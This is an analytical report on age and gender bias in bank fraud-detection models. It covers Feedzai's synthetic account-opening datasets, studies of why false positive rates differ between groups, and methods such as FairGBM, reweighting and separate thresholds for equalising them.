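To make the artificial applications, the researchers trained models on the real data, kept the features that the five best models relied on most, and cut these by hand from 43 to 30. To protect applicants' privacy, they added random noise to the columns and grouped ages and incomes into bands. They then trained 70 versions of a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial applications and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They discarded 20 versions that could not reproduce the monthly numbers of applications and frauds. From the rest, they chose the one whose data allowed a fraud classifier to reach the highest recall. Finally, they sampled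 its output to match the real monthly pattern and made sure no artificial application was identical to a real one.

The base dataset has roughly the same age pattern as the real one. In the other five, the researchers changed the group sizes, the fraud rates or the usefulness of the features.

| Dataset | Share of older applicants | Fraud rate, younger | Fraud rate, older | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
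| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | No added bias |
| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Smaller older group, equal fraud rates |
| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | Larger difference in fraud rates |
| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Two extra features make fraud easier to spot among younger applicants |
| Variant IV | 50% | 0.3%, then 1.5% | 1.7%, then 1.5% | Fraud rates differ only in the first six months |
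| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | The extra features help only in the first six months |

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 models on each dataset with LightGBM, a popular program that combines many decision trees. On the base dataset, the models with the highest recall had an FPR ratio of about 0.3. Many models were fairer on Variant I, but their ratios also varied more.

The older group's FPR was about 3.3 times the younger group's in both the base dataset and Variant II. This surprised the researchers, because fraud is almost five times as common among older applicants in Variant II, but only twice as common in the base data. Under the identity that links the FPR to the base rate, the ratio would be about 2.0 in the base data and 4.8 in Variant II if recall and precision were equal in both groups. Differences in recall and precision must therefore have widened the gap in the base data and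 narrowed it in Variant II.

On Variant III, the models caught more fraud at a similar FPR ratio. Recall was lower on Variants IV and V than on II and III, because patterns from the first six months no longer held. The models that did best on the base dataset were often not the best on Variants IV and V.

The synthetic data are a poor guide to real applicants. A model trained and tested on the real data caught 75.4% of fraud, compared with 56.0% for one trained and tested on the synthetic data. A model trained on real applications and tested on synthetic ones caught only 37.2%, so the synthetic frauds evidently differ a lot from real ones. The FPR ratio in the synthetic data is similar to that in the real data, but the model may be flagging quite different kinds of older people.

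The variants also can't show how common any of these biases are at banks, because Jesus and colleagues added the biases themselves. They intend the suite only for comparing methods and warn against using a model trained on it to detect real fraud.

### Recent studies that use the public datasets

Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, trained ordinary classifiers on the base dataset and compared age groups by flag rate instead of FPR. A logistic regression flagged older applicants at 53 times the rate of younger ones, but its recall rounded to zero, so the ratio is based on very few flags. For naive Bayes trained on the original mix of applications, the paper gives a ratio of 15.7 in one place and 3.0 in another.

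Yalcin and colleagues consider a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 acceptable when comparing how often the model flags older and younger applicants, but a perfect classifier would fail this test. In their training data, 3.5% of older applicants and 1.0% of younger ones are fraudulent. A model that flagged every fraud and no honest applicant would therefore flag older people about 3.5 times as often.

Their older group is also smaller, at 4.3% of applications compared with 23% for Jesus and colleagues, although both papers describe a split at age 50. The two teams probably divided the age bands at different points, so their results aren't directly comparable.

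*Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses all six datasets and compares FPRs by income and employment as well as age. It classes applicants with an income value below 0.5 as "poor". Jesus and colleagues converted incomes to quantiles before releasing the data, so "poor" probably means roughly the lower-earning half of this bank's applicants, regardless of their actual incomes.

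*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) uses a different standard, under which an applicant's score should not change if the applicant's age were different. Its method did well on this standard with little loss of performance, but a bank that meets the standard could still have unequal error rates across age groups, for example by wrongly rejecting older people more often.

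All three studies use the same synthetic records, so none of them adds evidence about real applicants.

### Experiments with invented groups

To study what causes unequal error rates, Pombal and colleagues assigned each of the bank's real applications to an artificial group, A or B, so that they could control how the groups differed. For each type of bias, they made ten versions of the data with different random assignments. They trained six types of model, each with 50 combinations of settings, both with and without the group as a feature. For each version, they looked at the model with the highest recall at an overall FPR of 5% and counted a ratio of the groups' error rates from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair.

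They first tested the effect of group size. They assigned applications to groups at random, so membership was unrelated to fraud or any other feature, and made group B 50%, 10% or 1% of the total. On average, the models treated both groups equally, even when one was tiny. But when the group sizes were very unequal, the results varied much more from one random version to the next, and some models were clearly unfair to one group or the other.

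A bank that audits a small group once may find a gap that is only noise, or miss a real one. By a rough calculation, two months of testing would include about 125,000 applications, or 1,250 from a group that makes up 1%. At an FPR of 5%, the model would wrongly flag about 62 of the group's applications, but chance could easily make that 47 or 77, an FPR of 3.8% or 6.2%. The group would have only a dozen or so frauds, so catching one more would raise recall by about eight percentage points.

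Next, the researchers made fraud two or four times as common in group A as in group B. The models had a higher FPR and a lower false negative rate (FNR) in group A.

### Why the two gaps move in opposite directions

A model that is given each applicant's group will use the difference in fraud rates between groups. If fraud is four times as common in group A as in group B, the model will score an applicant from group A as riskier than one from group B with the same suspicious detail, such as a strange email address. With a single threshold for both groups, the model therefore flags applicants from group A on weaker evidence.

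Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 applicants, with 160 frauds in group A and 40 in group B. In both groups, half of the frauds show strong warning signs, a quarter show weak ones and a quarter show none. Among honest applicants, 2% show strong signs and 6% show weak ones. The bank flags anyone whose probability of fraud is above 6%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds with strong signs | 80 | 20 |
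| Honest applicants with strong signs | 197 | 199 |
| Probability of fraud, given strong signs | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| Frauds with weak signs | 40 | 10 |
| Honest applicants with weak signs | 590 | 598 |
| Probability of fraud, given weak signs | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Applicants flagged | Strong or weak signs | Strong signs only |
| FPR | 8% | 2% |
| FNR | 25% | 50% |

The overall FPR is 5%, as the bank requires. Honest people in group A are four times as likely to be wrongly rejected as those in group B, while fraudsters in group B are twice as likely to get through. An auditor looking only at FNRs would conclude that the model does worse for group B.

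Opposite gaps can occur even when a classifier is calibrated, as in this example, where each score is exactly the probability of fraud in that group. Pombal and colleagues, however, take the gaps as a sign that the classifier is uncalibrated.

In the experiment, either removing the group from the features or equalising the groups' fraud rates in the training data was enough to balance the error rates. But the invented group was related to the other features only through fraud, so a model without the group column had little information about who belonged to which group. Real characteristics are harder to remove because other features can reveal them. Employment status, for example, may be a proxy for age, because retired people are mostly old. Removing age from a real model would probably do less to balance the error rates than removing the group did here.

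### Features and labels that favour one group

The researchers then gave the groups equal sizes and equal fraud rates, but added two features that separated fraudulent from honest applications well in group B and hardly at all in group A. This time the models wrongly flagged more of group A's honest applicants and missed more of its fraud.

Equalising the fraud rates could not help, since they were already equal. Removing the group from the features widened the FPR gap, probably because a model without the group as an input applies group B's patterns to everyone, while a model with it can learn to ignore the two features for group A. Random forests, which had been the fairest models in the other experiments, were the least fair in this one.

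A bank that removes a protected characteristic may therefore increase the disparity. Feedzai's *CRAI Keynote Responsible AI the TRUST Framework* (2025) adds that deleting such characteristics prevents the bank from measuring the bias. A bank can still measure the bias if it keeps applicants' ages for audits without giving them to the model.

In the last set of experiments, Pombal and colleagues started with equal fraud rates and relabelled honest applicants in group A as fraudsters until the group's apparent fraud rate was twice that of group B. They relabelled only the training data, so they could still test the models against the true labels. The gap in false positive rates was larger than when fraud really was twice as common in group A, because the false labels also made the models less precise for that group.

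When the true fraud rate is 1%, mislabelling about one in a hundred honest applicants as fraudulent is enough to double the recorded rate.

The researchers also tried the reverse, making fraud truly twice as common in group A but relabelling some of its frauds as honest until both groups had the same labelled fraud rate. The models then had similar FPRs and FNRs in both groups. Deliberate relabelling can therefore even out error rates, although it trains the model to treat some frauds as honest. *GFLC* (2025) instead uses the BAF data to test methods that try to correct wrong labels.

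### How a model changes the data it learns from

In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues used the real applications and age groups to study how a bank's wrongful blocks distort its later models. They assumed that the bank records every flagged applicant as a fraudster, which they describe as common practice, and that it correctly labels the frauds the model misses.

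The researchers trained a first model on three months of correctly labelled applications, used a fourth month to set the threshold and tested the model on a fifth. They then moved forward one month at a time, for four rounds in all, training each new model on labels partly produced by earlier models. In every round, the bank would believe its false positive rate was 5%.

The false positive rate, measured against the true labels, roughly tripled. By the last round, the model wrongly flagged about 30% of honest older applicants, up from 8%, and about 15% of honest younger ones. The paper also gives 15% as the younger group's starting rate, but that must be a misprint, since the paper describes a threefold increase.

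The growth follows from how the bank sets the threshold. Suppose the first model wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants. The bank records them as fraudsters, so when it checks the next model, flagging similar people counts as a success. It lowers the threshold until the new model also flags 5% of the applicants still recorded as honest. If each model ranks applicants similarly, the true FPR rises from 5% to 9.8%, then 14.3% and 18.5%. The last figure is close to the reported result, in which rates of 30% for a fifth of applicants and 15% for the rest average 18%.

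The gap in FPR between the age groups grew to about 15 percentage points. The ratio changed much less, since older applicants' FPR was already well above younger applicants' in the first round and was about twice as high in the last. The feedback mainly multiplied wrongful rejections in both groups, which harmed more people in the group that started with the higher rate.

Setting separate thresholds to equalise the two groups' FPRs didn't stop the gap from growing, because those thresholds relied on the same wrong labels. Discarding older training data brought the true FPR closer to 5% but widened the difference between the groups.

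A real bank that monitored its flag rate might notice the problem sooner, because it would see the share of rejected applicants rise from about 6% to nearly 20%. Random audits like those Deng proposes could also break the cycle.

The paper also simulates fraudsters who adapt to the model. The researchers again used invented groups of equal size with equal fraud rates, and added two features that made fraud easy to detect in one group during training. In the test data these features were useless, as if that group's fraudsters had learned to avoid detection.

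Both recall and fairness fell. The models did worse than models trained without the two features, because they had relied on those features and failed to learn other useful patterns. The models that looked best before the change were no longer best after it, so a bank that chooses a model by its past recall may pick one that depends on a clue fraudsters are about to remove.

### Which causes could explain the bank's age gap

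In the bank's real application data, the models had a higher false positive rate for older people, and fraud was about twice as common among applications in their name. The findings on the effects of group size, unequal features and adapting fraudsters come from simulations with invented groups. The feedback study used real ages and outcomes but simulated the retraining and the wrong labels.

Chance and wrong labels are unlikely to explain the gap at this bank. The older group has roughly 12,000 applications a month, far too many for chance to produce a difference this large in study after study. The bank labelled accounts by what their holders did over several months, and it had rejected almost nobody for suspected fraud.

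The difference in fraud rates is the best-supported explanation. If recall and precision were the same for both age groups, it would make older applicants' FPR about twice that of younger ones. The measured ratio is 2.2 to 3.0, so the remaining factor of 1.1 to 1.5 must come from differences in recall or precision.

Features that work less well for older people could cause some of that, but Pombal and colleagues give an example that would have the opposite effect. They suggest that fraudsters posing as older people use fake email addresses, which would make fraud easier to detect in the older group and so raise the FPR of younger applicants.

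Recall by age would help settle the question, but the published tables report it only for all applicants combined. If the models catch a larger share of fraud among older applicants, the higher fraud rate could explain the whole gap, as in the example with groups A and B. If they catch a smaller share, the models are worse at telling honest older applicants from fraudsters who pose as them, and the bank would need better features for that group.

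## Methods for equalising false positive rates, tested on the same bank's data

Feedzai's researchers tested three ways to narrow the gap in false positive rates (FPRs) between this bank's older and younger applicants. They selected trained models for fairness as well as recall, gave some past applications more weight in training, and trained models under a constraint that penalises unequal FPRs. A fourth method gives each age group its own threshold.

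| Method | Recall before | Recall after | FPR ratio before | FPR ratio after | When the bank must know the age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing models for fairness | 68.4% | 64.0% | 0.35 | 0.74 | When comparing models |
| Reweighting training data | No exact figure | About 77% | No exact figure | Above 0.85 | In training |
| Training under a constraint | 67.3% | 66.6% | 0.36 | 0.80 | In training |
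| Separate thresholds | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | When setting thresholds and at every decision |

Recall isn't comparable between the rows because the studies split the bank's data differently. The FPR ratio also means little without recall. A bank that rejected 5% of applicants at random would have a perfect ratio of 1, but it would catch only 5% of fraud.

### Choosing among trained models

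Cruz and colleagues changed only how the bank picks its model. Instead of ranking the candidates by recall alone, their search gives each one a score that also counts fairness:

**score = α × recall + (1 − α) × FPR ratio**

With α at 0.5, a model with 68.4% recall and a ratio of 0.35 scores 0.52, while one with 64.0% recall and a ratio of 0.74 scores 0.69. This search therefore selects the second model instead of the first, which the usual search would select.

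The candidates included five types of model with many different settings. For each candidate, the researchers dropped enough honest applications from the training data to raise the share of fraud to 5%, 10% or 20%. The Hyperband version of the search starts by training a large batch of candidates on about 1% of the training data, then repeatedly keeps the best-scoring third and trains them on three times as much data. With the same amount of computing, it tries about six times as many candidates as a random search.

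The result in the table comes from a version that adjusts α during the search. For example, if the candidates so far average 60% recall and a ratio of 0.3, it lowers α to 0.35, which puts more weight on fairness. With α fixed at 0.5, Hyperband reached a ratio of 0.81, but recall fell to 52.6%.

Cruz and colleagues calculate that the fairer models approved 411 more honest older applicants a month. But the target for the overall FPR stayed at 5%, so the models must have rejected about 400 more honest younger applicants a month. If older people make up a fifth of honest applicants, their FPR fell from about 10.4% to 6.3%, and younger people's rose from about 3.7% to 4.7%. The fairer models also missed more fraud, perhaps 30 to 40 extra cases a month at this bank's volume.

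The bank needs to know past applicants' ages to compare the models, but the model it picks doesn't need an applicant's age to make a decision.

### Reweighting or discarding training data

*Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* changes the data instead. Its method, FADO, first trains one model to predict whether each past application was fraudulent and another to predict the applicant's age group. It then measures the uncertainty of each prediction using entropy, which is 1 for a prediction of 50% and close to 0 for a prediction near 0% or 100%.

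An application gets a high value if both models' predictions for it are uncertain. If the fraud prediction is uncertain, the application probably contains something the fraud model hasn't already learned. If the age prediction is uncertain, the application's features reveal little about age, so a classifier trained on it is less likely to link age with fraud. A weight α again sets the balance between the two uncertainties.

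The bank can use these values to give the more valuable applications more weight while still training on all of them. Or it can discard the least valuable honest applications from younger people until both groups have the same fraud rate. Since fraud is about twice as common among older applicants, this removes roughly half of the younger group's honest applications.

Weighting worked better, probably because it kept all the data. The researchers trained 25 models on each version of the data, and some had recall of about 77% and a fairness ratio above 0.85. They report fairness gains of up to 40 percentage points, with a loss of less than one point in performance. FADO also did better than both discarding applications at random and an older reweighting method.

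These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the best models by their results on the test data, which a bank can't do in advance. They also tried more configurations of FADO than of the other methods, so FADO had more chances to produce a good result by luck.

FADO needs the age groups only to prepare the training data. In the experiment, however, the classifier also received each applicant's age when making decisions.

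### Training boosted trees under a constraint

FairGBM modifies LightGBM, a program in which each new decision tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. To do this, the program must calculate how a small change in each applicant's score would affect the total error.

The FPR doesn't help with that calculation because it depends on how many honest applicants score above the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, moving someone's score from 30% to 31% changes nothing. The FPR changes only when a score crosses the threshold, and then it jumps, so it gives the program no information about which scores to lower or by how much.

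Cruz and colleagues replace the count with a smooth substitute. Each honest applicant with a fraud score of s adds −log(1 − s) to their group's total. That is about 0.05 for a score of 5%, 0.69 for 50% and 3.0 for 95%. Any reduction in an honest applicant's score now lowers the total, and the effect is greatest at the highest scores.

The program also keeps a multiplier, λ, for each group, which sets how heavily it penalises a gap between that group and the one with the highest FPR. All the multipliers start at zero. Training then repeats two steps:

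1. The program adds a tree that reduces the prediction error plus λ times the gap, measured with the smooth substitute.
2. It counts the real false positives and updates each multiplier: **new λ = old λ + step size × (highest group FPR − this group's FPR)**.

Suppose older applicants have an FPR of 10% and younger ones 4%. With a step size of 10, the younger group's multiplier rises by 0.6. The next tree lowers the scores of honest older applicants and raises those of honest younger ones. If the gap reverses, the other multiplier grows and moves the scores back. The second step uses real counts because a model could equalise the substitute and still have unequal FPRs.

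The FPRs are equal only at the threshold used in training, a score of 50%. If the bank later moved the threshold to bring the overall FPR to 5%, the gap could reopen. The researchers therefore added the 5% limit as another constraint, so that training shifts the scores and the threshold stays at 50%. The scores are then no longer probabilities of fraud, so a bank can't compare them directly with a threshold based on costs.

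The researchers trained 100 FairGBM models and 100 ordinary LightGBM models, then selected the best with different weights on recall and fairness.

| Weight on recall | LightGBM recall | LightGBM FPR ratio | FairGBM recall | FairGBM FPR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 67.3% | 0.36 | 66.6% | 0.80 |
| 75% | 61.1% | 0.67 | 65.9% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 55.8% | 0.78 | 64.7% | 0.90 |

In the first row, the difference in recall is small enough to be due to chance. The LightGBM columns show what the bank could achieve just by choosing among ordinary models, as in the 2021 study. At the two lower weights, FairGBM was fairer and better at catching fraud. Another constrained method reached a ratio of 0.98 but caught only about 24% of fraud.

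FairGBM took about 2.4 times as long to train as LightGBM. It needs applicants' age groups during training but not afterwards.

All three studies come from Feedzai and test the company's own methods on data from a single bank. The results may differ at a bank where the gap has another cause.

### A separate threshold for each group

A bank can also equalise FPRs without retraining its model. It looks at the model's scores for past honest applicants in each group and sets that group's threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. It then has to know every new applicant's group. Applicants already state their age, but Cruz and colleagues object that using the same approach for ethnicity or religion would force companies to ask all their customers for that information.

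None of the three Feedzai studies tested separate thresholds on the bank's applications. This example uses invented numbers that resemble the bank's. There are 10,000 older applicants, including 200 fraudsters, and 40,000 younger applicants, including 400 fraudsters. The scores are accurate probabilities of fraud. The bank first rejects everyone who scores above 5%, then switches to thresholds of 9% for older applicants and 3% for younger ones.

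| | Older, one threshold | Older, own threshold | Younger, one threshold | Younger, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5% | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| Honest applicants rejected | 980 | 490 | 1,500 | 1,980 |
| FPR | 10.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Frauds caught | 150 | 115 | 260 | 280 |
| Recall | 75% | 57.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Precision | 13% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

With this change, the bank rejects 490 fewer honest older applicants and 480 more honest younger ones. It misses 35 more frauds in the older group and catches 20 more in the younger one, so it misses 15 more overall and its recall falls from 68.3% to 65.8%.

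Most of the benefit comes from raising the older group's threshold. If the bank made only that change, it would avoid wrongly rejecting the same 490 older applicants and miss 35 more frauds, without harming any younger applicants. The FPRs would be 5.0% for the older group and 3.8% for the younger group, a ratio of 0.76. Lowering the younger group's threshold as well would close the remaining gap by rejecting 480 more honest younger applicants.

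A 5% threshold makes sense if a missed fraud costs the bank 19 times as much as a wrong rejection, for example €380 and €20. At those costs, raising the older group's threshold costs the bank €3,500, and lowering the younger group's costs another €2,000. The bank can therefore equalise the rates at lower cost if it treats the 5% limit on the overall FPR as a maximum rather than a target.

In *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (2022), M Y, Ravindran and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each country on real online payments at the software company Adobe. Their fraud classifier didn't use the customer's country as an input, but its error rates still differed between countries. For each country, they tried a range of thresholds, discarded those with an FPR far above the average, and picked the remaining one with the best balance of precision and recall. This considerably reduced the differences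 in both FPRs and false negative rates.

Their standard for fairness is loose, though. A country passes if its error rate is within two standard deviations of the average across countries. With five groups or fewer, every group passes however unequal the rates are, so the test would be useless for comparing two age groups. They intend it for characteristics with many values, such as country or currency.

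They also set thresholds for combinations of characteristics with as few as 100 payments. At an FPR of 5%, a threshold based on 100 payments would rest on about five false positives, so few that the threshold might create a gap where there was none.

### Whether simple thresholds match the other methods

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that separate thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tested at every level of fairness. They trained about 11,000 models on US census and medical survey data, using 20 combinations of models and fairness methods, including FairGBM. Their result is evidence against the view in the Feedzai papers, two of which had André Cruz as first author before this study, that separate thresholds are a poor substitute for training a fairer model.

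Earlier comparisons had often been uneven, because one method started from a better model or aimed for stricter equality than another. Cruz and Hardt dealt with this by "unprocessing" each model. They took a model trained for fairness and found the threshold for each group that made it most accurate, regardless of fairness, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and adjusted its thresholds to allow different amounts of inequality.

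Their main results concern race, and they judged models by overall accuracy. Accuracy is almost useless for account-opening fraud, since a model that approves every application is correct about 99% of the time. They also tried to equalise both recall and FPRs, which is harder than equalising FPRs alone. A bank can get any FPR it wants by setting one threshold per group, but it may have to make some decisions at random to match both rates exactly.

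There is still good reason to expect a similar result for fraud. Suppose a bank wants an FPR of exactly 5% in each group. It catches the most fraud in a group by flagging the applicants with the highest probability of fraud until it has flagged 5% of the honest ones. If the model's scores rank applicants within each group as well as the data allow, no other method can catch more. FairGBM could catch more only if it ranked applicants within a group more accurately than the model does.

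A bank that wants equal FPRs should therefore try separate thresholds before anything more complicated, if it knows each customer's group and can legally use that information. Otherwise, it can still use the other three methods.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies add little direct evidence about equalising false positive rates in fraud detection, partly because several measure other outcomes. On the public version of the bank's data, Yalcin and colleagues tested a method that rewrites each application's features to hide the applicant's age group. After training on equal numbers of older and younger applicants, and of fraudulent and honest applications, the model flagged older people at 1.18 times the rate of younger people, within the study's range for fairness. But its accuracy was 72%. Since almost all applicants are honest, it must have wrongly flagged about 28% of them, more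 than five times the bank's limit.

Ordinary classifiers trained on the same balanced sample had reported recall of 72% to 77% and precision of 77% to 82%. These results seem much better, but they match the reported accuracy only if about half of the test cases were fraudulent, which inflates precision.

Singh, Kalita and Singh (*Operationalizing Fairness*, 2026) look for the fairest single threshold for all groups, because they regard separate thresholds for each group as unlawful in fields such as US lending. Their method weighs missed cases, false positives and the gap in recall between groups, then raises the threshold if it would otherwise flag more cases than staff can handle. Staff capacity alone determined the threshold in over 80% of the configurations they tested. A fraud team that can review only a fixed number of alerts may likewise have little room to adjust a shared threshold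 for fairness.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that existing methods tend to move unfairness from one measure to another without removing it. It used four standard datasets, including one on German loans and one on a Portuguese bank's marketing, but none on fraud. The same pattern appears in the threshold example above, where equalising the FPRs took the older group's recall from 10 points higher than the younger group's to 12.5 points lower, and widened the gap in precision.

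*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal precision can be compatible if people's behaviour can change. It first equalises error rates by adjusting a model's decisions, then changes the consequences of those decisions so that precision can be equal too. A bank might apply the idea by giving all new customers a small credit line at first. Fraudsters would then gain less by posing as older people, which might shrink the difference in fraud rates that drives much of the FPR gap.

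### Whether false positive rates should be equal

The case for equal FPRs is that honest applicants should face the same risk of being refused an account, whatever their age. The argument is particularly strong for account opening, where the higher fraud rate among "older" applicants comes partly from thieves who lie about their age. With a single threshold, honest older people are refused more often partly because of these thieves.

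M Y and colleagues reject equal flag rates because, unlike equal false positive rates, they don't allow a bank to flag a larger share of people in a group with more fraud.

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues made the best-known objection to equalising FPRs in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), which is about whether to release defendants before trial. They argue that holding everyone to the same risk threshold best balances public safety against the cost of detention. Groups can have different FPRs under that policy because their members' risks are spread differently. Equalising the FPRs then requires different thresholds for different groups, which treats people with the same risk differently.

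With separate thresholds, the bank in the example accepts an older applicant who has a 7% chance of being a fraudster and rejects a younger one who has a 4% chance. The younger applicant could reasonably complain that the bank turned them down because of their age.

An FPR can also change even if the bank treats people the same way. Suppose the bank's advertising attracts another 9,800 honest older applicants, all with very low scores. The older group's FPR under the single threshold falls from 10% to 5%, but the bank still rejects the same 980 honest people. An auditor who looked only at the FPR would think the bank had become much fairer.

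One reply is that equal scores may not mean equal risk, because the model learned from biased labels. In the example, 525 older applicants score between 5% and 9%, and 35 of them (6.7%) are recorded as frauds. If 20 of those 35 were honest people whom an old rule had blocked and the bank had recorded as fraudsters, the true risk would be 2.9%, lower than that of the younger applicants who score between 3% and 5%. A single threshold would then reject the safer older applicants and accept the riskier younger ones.

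This reply is weaker for the bank Feedzai studied, because that bank accepted almost everyone and then watched what they did with their accounts. It matters more for card payments and for banks that record every block as a fraud. Even in those cases, equalising the measured FPRs may not solve the problem, because the bank would calculate them from the same wrong labels. The bank would first need better labels, for example from random audits.

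A second reply is that the bank may have worse information about one group, and more of that group's honest members may then end up with suspicious scores. A score can be correct on average and still be a poor guide to individuals. If the bank gave every older applicant a score of 2%, the group's fraud rate, the scores would be accurate for the group but would not help the bank tell honest applicants from fraudsters. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' rule treats suspicious scores consistently, but it gives the bank no reason to collect better information.

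Some researchers therefore prefer to treat unequal error rates as a warning sign rather than correct them directly. Cruz and Hardt mention this position without taking sides. For the bank in Feedzai's studies, it would mean looking for features that distinguish honest older applicants from impostors. Unlike separate thresholds, such features could let the bank reject fewer honest older people without rejecting more honest younger ones or missing more fraud.

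The objection also applies to FairGBM, which uses one threshold for everyone but is trained in a way that lowers honest older applicants' scores and raises honest younger applicants' scores. If the model can infer age from other features, two people with the same real risk may get different scores because of their ages. This has a similar effect to separate thresholds but is harder for a rejected applicant to notice.

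Choosing the fairest of several ordinary models with similar recall is much less problematic, because the bank still applies the same threshold to everyone and catches almost as much fraud.

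## Audits of card payment models by gender and by country

In 2024 Featurespace, a British company that sells fraud detection software, published what it described as the first bias audit of payment fraud models. Kamalaruban and colleagues, most of whom worked there, compared error rates for men and women in two sets of simulated card payments. False positive rates (FPRs) and precision differed between the genders, and leaving gender out of the model didn't help. There is less evidence from real payments, and the main published example, from the software company Adobe, compares countries instead of genders.

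### How the Featurespace audit worked

The first dataset, Sparkov, contains payments by 1,000 simulated cardholders at 800 merchants in 2019 and 2020. The second, IBMCard, comes from an IBM simulation of 2,000 U.S. residents who travel around the world, and covers several decades. Both include each cardholder's gender, age and location.

For each dataset, the researchers trained LightGBM models on features that describe how the cardholder usually spends. They discarded most of the training payments so that just under 5% of the rest were fraudulent. They trained each model ten times with different random settings and averaged the results.

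They then set one threshold for everyone, at the point where the model produced five false positives for each fraud it caught.

The researchers compared men and women on protection and on service. The protection measures included recall and the share of stolen money that the model flagged, which gives a €1,000 fraud more weight than a €10 one. The service measures were precision and the false positive rate. For each measure, they divided the difference between the genders by the larger of the two values and counted any result above 0.05 as significant bias.

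At the shared threshold, the service measures showed significant bias only after normalisation, and the protection measures showed none with or without it. The researchers used absolute differences, so these results show that men and women had different rates but not which gender was worse off.

### Why small rates need a relative measure

These invented rates show how much normalisation can change a result.

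| | Men | Women | Difference | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low FPR | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.0005 | 0.33 |
| Higher FPR | 5.00% | 5.05% | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Recall | 80% | 76% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 20% | 24% | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The FPRs differ by 0.05 percentage points in both of the first two rows. In the first row, women's FPR is 50% higher than men's. In the second, the difference matters much less to any one customer, because the model wrongly flags about 5% of honest payments in both groups.

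Without normalisation, a cut-off of 0.05 for the difference in false positive r

ates (FPR) between groups can miss even the most extreme inequality. Suppose 0.5% of payments are fraudulent and a model catches 80% of them, with five false positives for each fraud caught. Its overall FPR is about 2%. If women made half of the payments and every false positive fell on them, their FPR would be about 4% and men's would be zero. The difference would be about 0.04, which is below the cut-off, so the model would pass.

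The last two rows of the table describe the same model, and the FNR is one minus recall, but the normalised difference is 0.05 for recall and 0.17 for the FNR. Dividing a gap by a smaller number makes it look larger. The audit measured service by rates that are small at this threshold, but measured protection mainly by the share of fraud caught. If recall was high, this choice alone could make protection look more equal than service. I don't think the audit establishes that protection was in fact more equal.

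### Whether 0.05 is a sensible cut-off

Kamalaruban and colleagues took the 0.05 cut-off from *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods of training fairer models. But the main text of that paper sets no general limit of 0.05. Han and colleagues judged whether commonly used datasets, none of them on fraud, show enough bias to be useful for testing such methods. They call these judgements "our own recommendation" and advise choosing measures to suit the application. Their recommendations exclude one dataset on bank customers, even though the rate of positive predictions differed by almost 11 percentage points between age groups, a gap that varied widely from run to run.

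For FPRs, a normalised difference of 0.05 is the same as a ratio of 0.95. This is much stricter than the 0.8 limit Pombal and colleagues used for the ratio of error rates in their account-opening experiments.

A difference in fraud rates could also be enough to push the FPR gap past the cut-off. In the IBMCard test data, the normalised difference between men's and women's fraud rates was 0.101. If precision and recall were equal for both genders, the FPRs would also differ by about 0.10, twice the cut-off. In Sparkov, the difference in fraud rates was 0.024, too small to explain a significant FPR gap by itself.

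Chance is another possible explanation, because "significant" here doesn't mean statistically significant. The Sparkov test data contain 556,000 payments, but they come from only 924 cardholders, and one person's unusual habits can trigger many flags. If half of the cardholders were women, everyone made the same number of payments, and individual FPRs varied with a standard deviation equal to their average, the normalised gap would average about 0.05 even if the model worked equally well for men and women. Repeating the training ten times doesn't remove this problem, because the test payments stay the same.

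An auditor could test whether a gap between genders is due to chance by randomly reassigning gender among the cardholders many times and counting how often a gap at least as large as the real one appears. Even a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance may be too small to matter, so the auditor should also report how many extra honest payments the model flags.

### Protection gaps with separate thresholds

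Kamalaruban and colleagues also gave each gender its own threshold, so that both had the same number of false positives per fraud caught. Significant gaps in protection then appeared when the limit was only a few false positives per fraud caught. In IBMCard, they appeared even at a limit of five, although a single threshold with the same overall limit had shown no significant gap.

The same model can produce both results. In this invented example, men and women each make 100,000 payments, of which 500 are fraudulent.

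| | Men, shared threshold | Women, shared threshold | Men, own threshold | Women, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 400 | 400 | 420 | 370 |
| False positives | 1,600 | 2,400 | 2,100 | 1,850 |
| False positives per fraud caught | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| FPR | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 84% | 74% |

The model is worse at telling honest payments from fraudulent ones for women than for men. With a shared threshold, it protects both equally but raises more false alarms for women. Separate thresholds give both genders the same number of false alarms per fraud caught, but the model then misses 130 frauds against women and 80 against men. An auditor who tested only one of these arrangements could conclude that the model's only problem was false alarms, or that its only problem was missed fraud.

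At the strictest limits, recall falls for both men and women, which may shrink the gap between them or make it harder to see. The gap can be small because the model misses nearly all fraud against both groups.

### Removing gender and the problem of proxies

The researchers trained each model with and without the cardholder's gender. Removing gender didn't reduce the bias, and they attribute this to proxies for gender. The type of shop could be one, if men and women shop in different places.

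Their result doesn't prove this, though. A model can make more mistakes about women without inferring gender, for example by flagging a spending pattern that looks like fraud and happens to be more common among women. And if gender was of little use to the model, removing it would change almost nothing. In simulated data, any link between gender and spending comes from the rules of the simulation, so it may not resemble the link in real payments.

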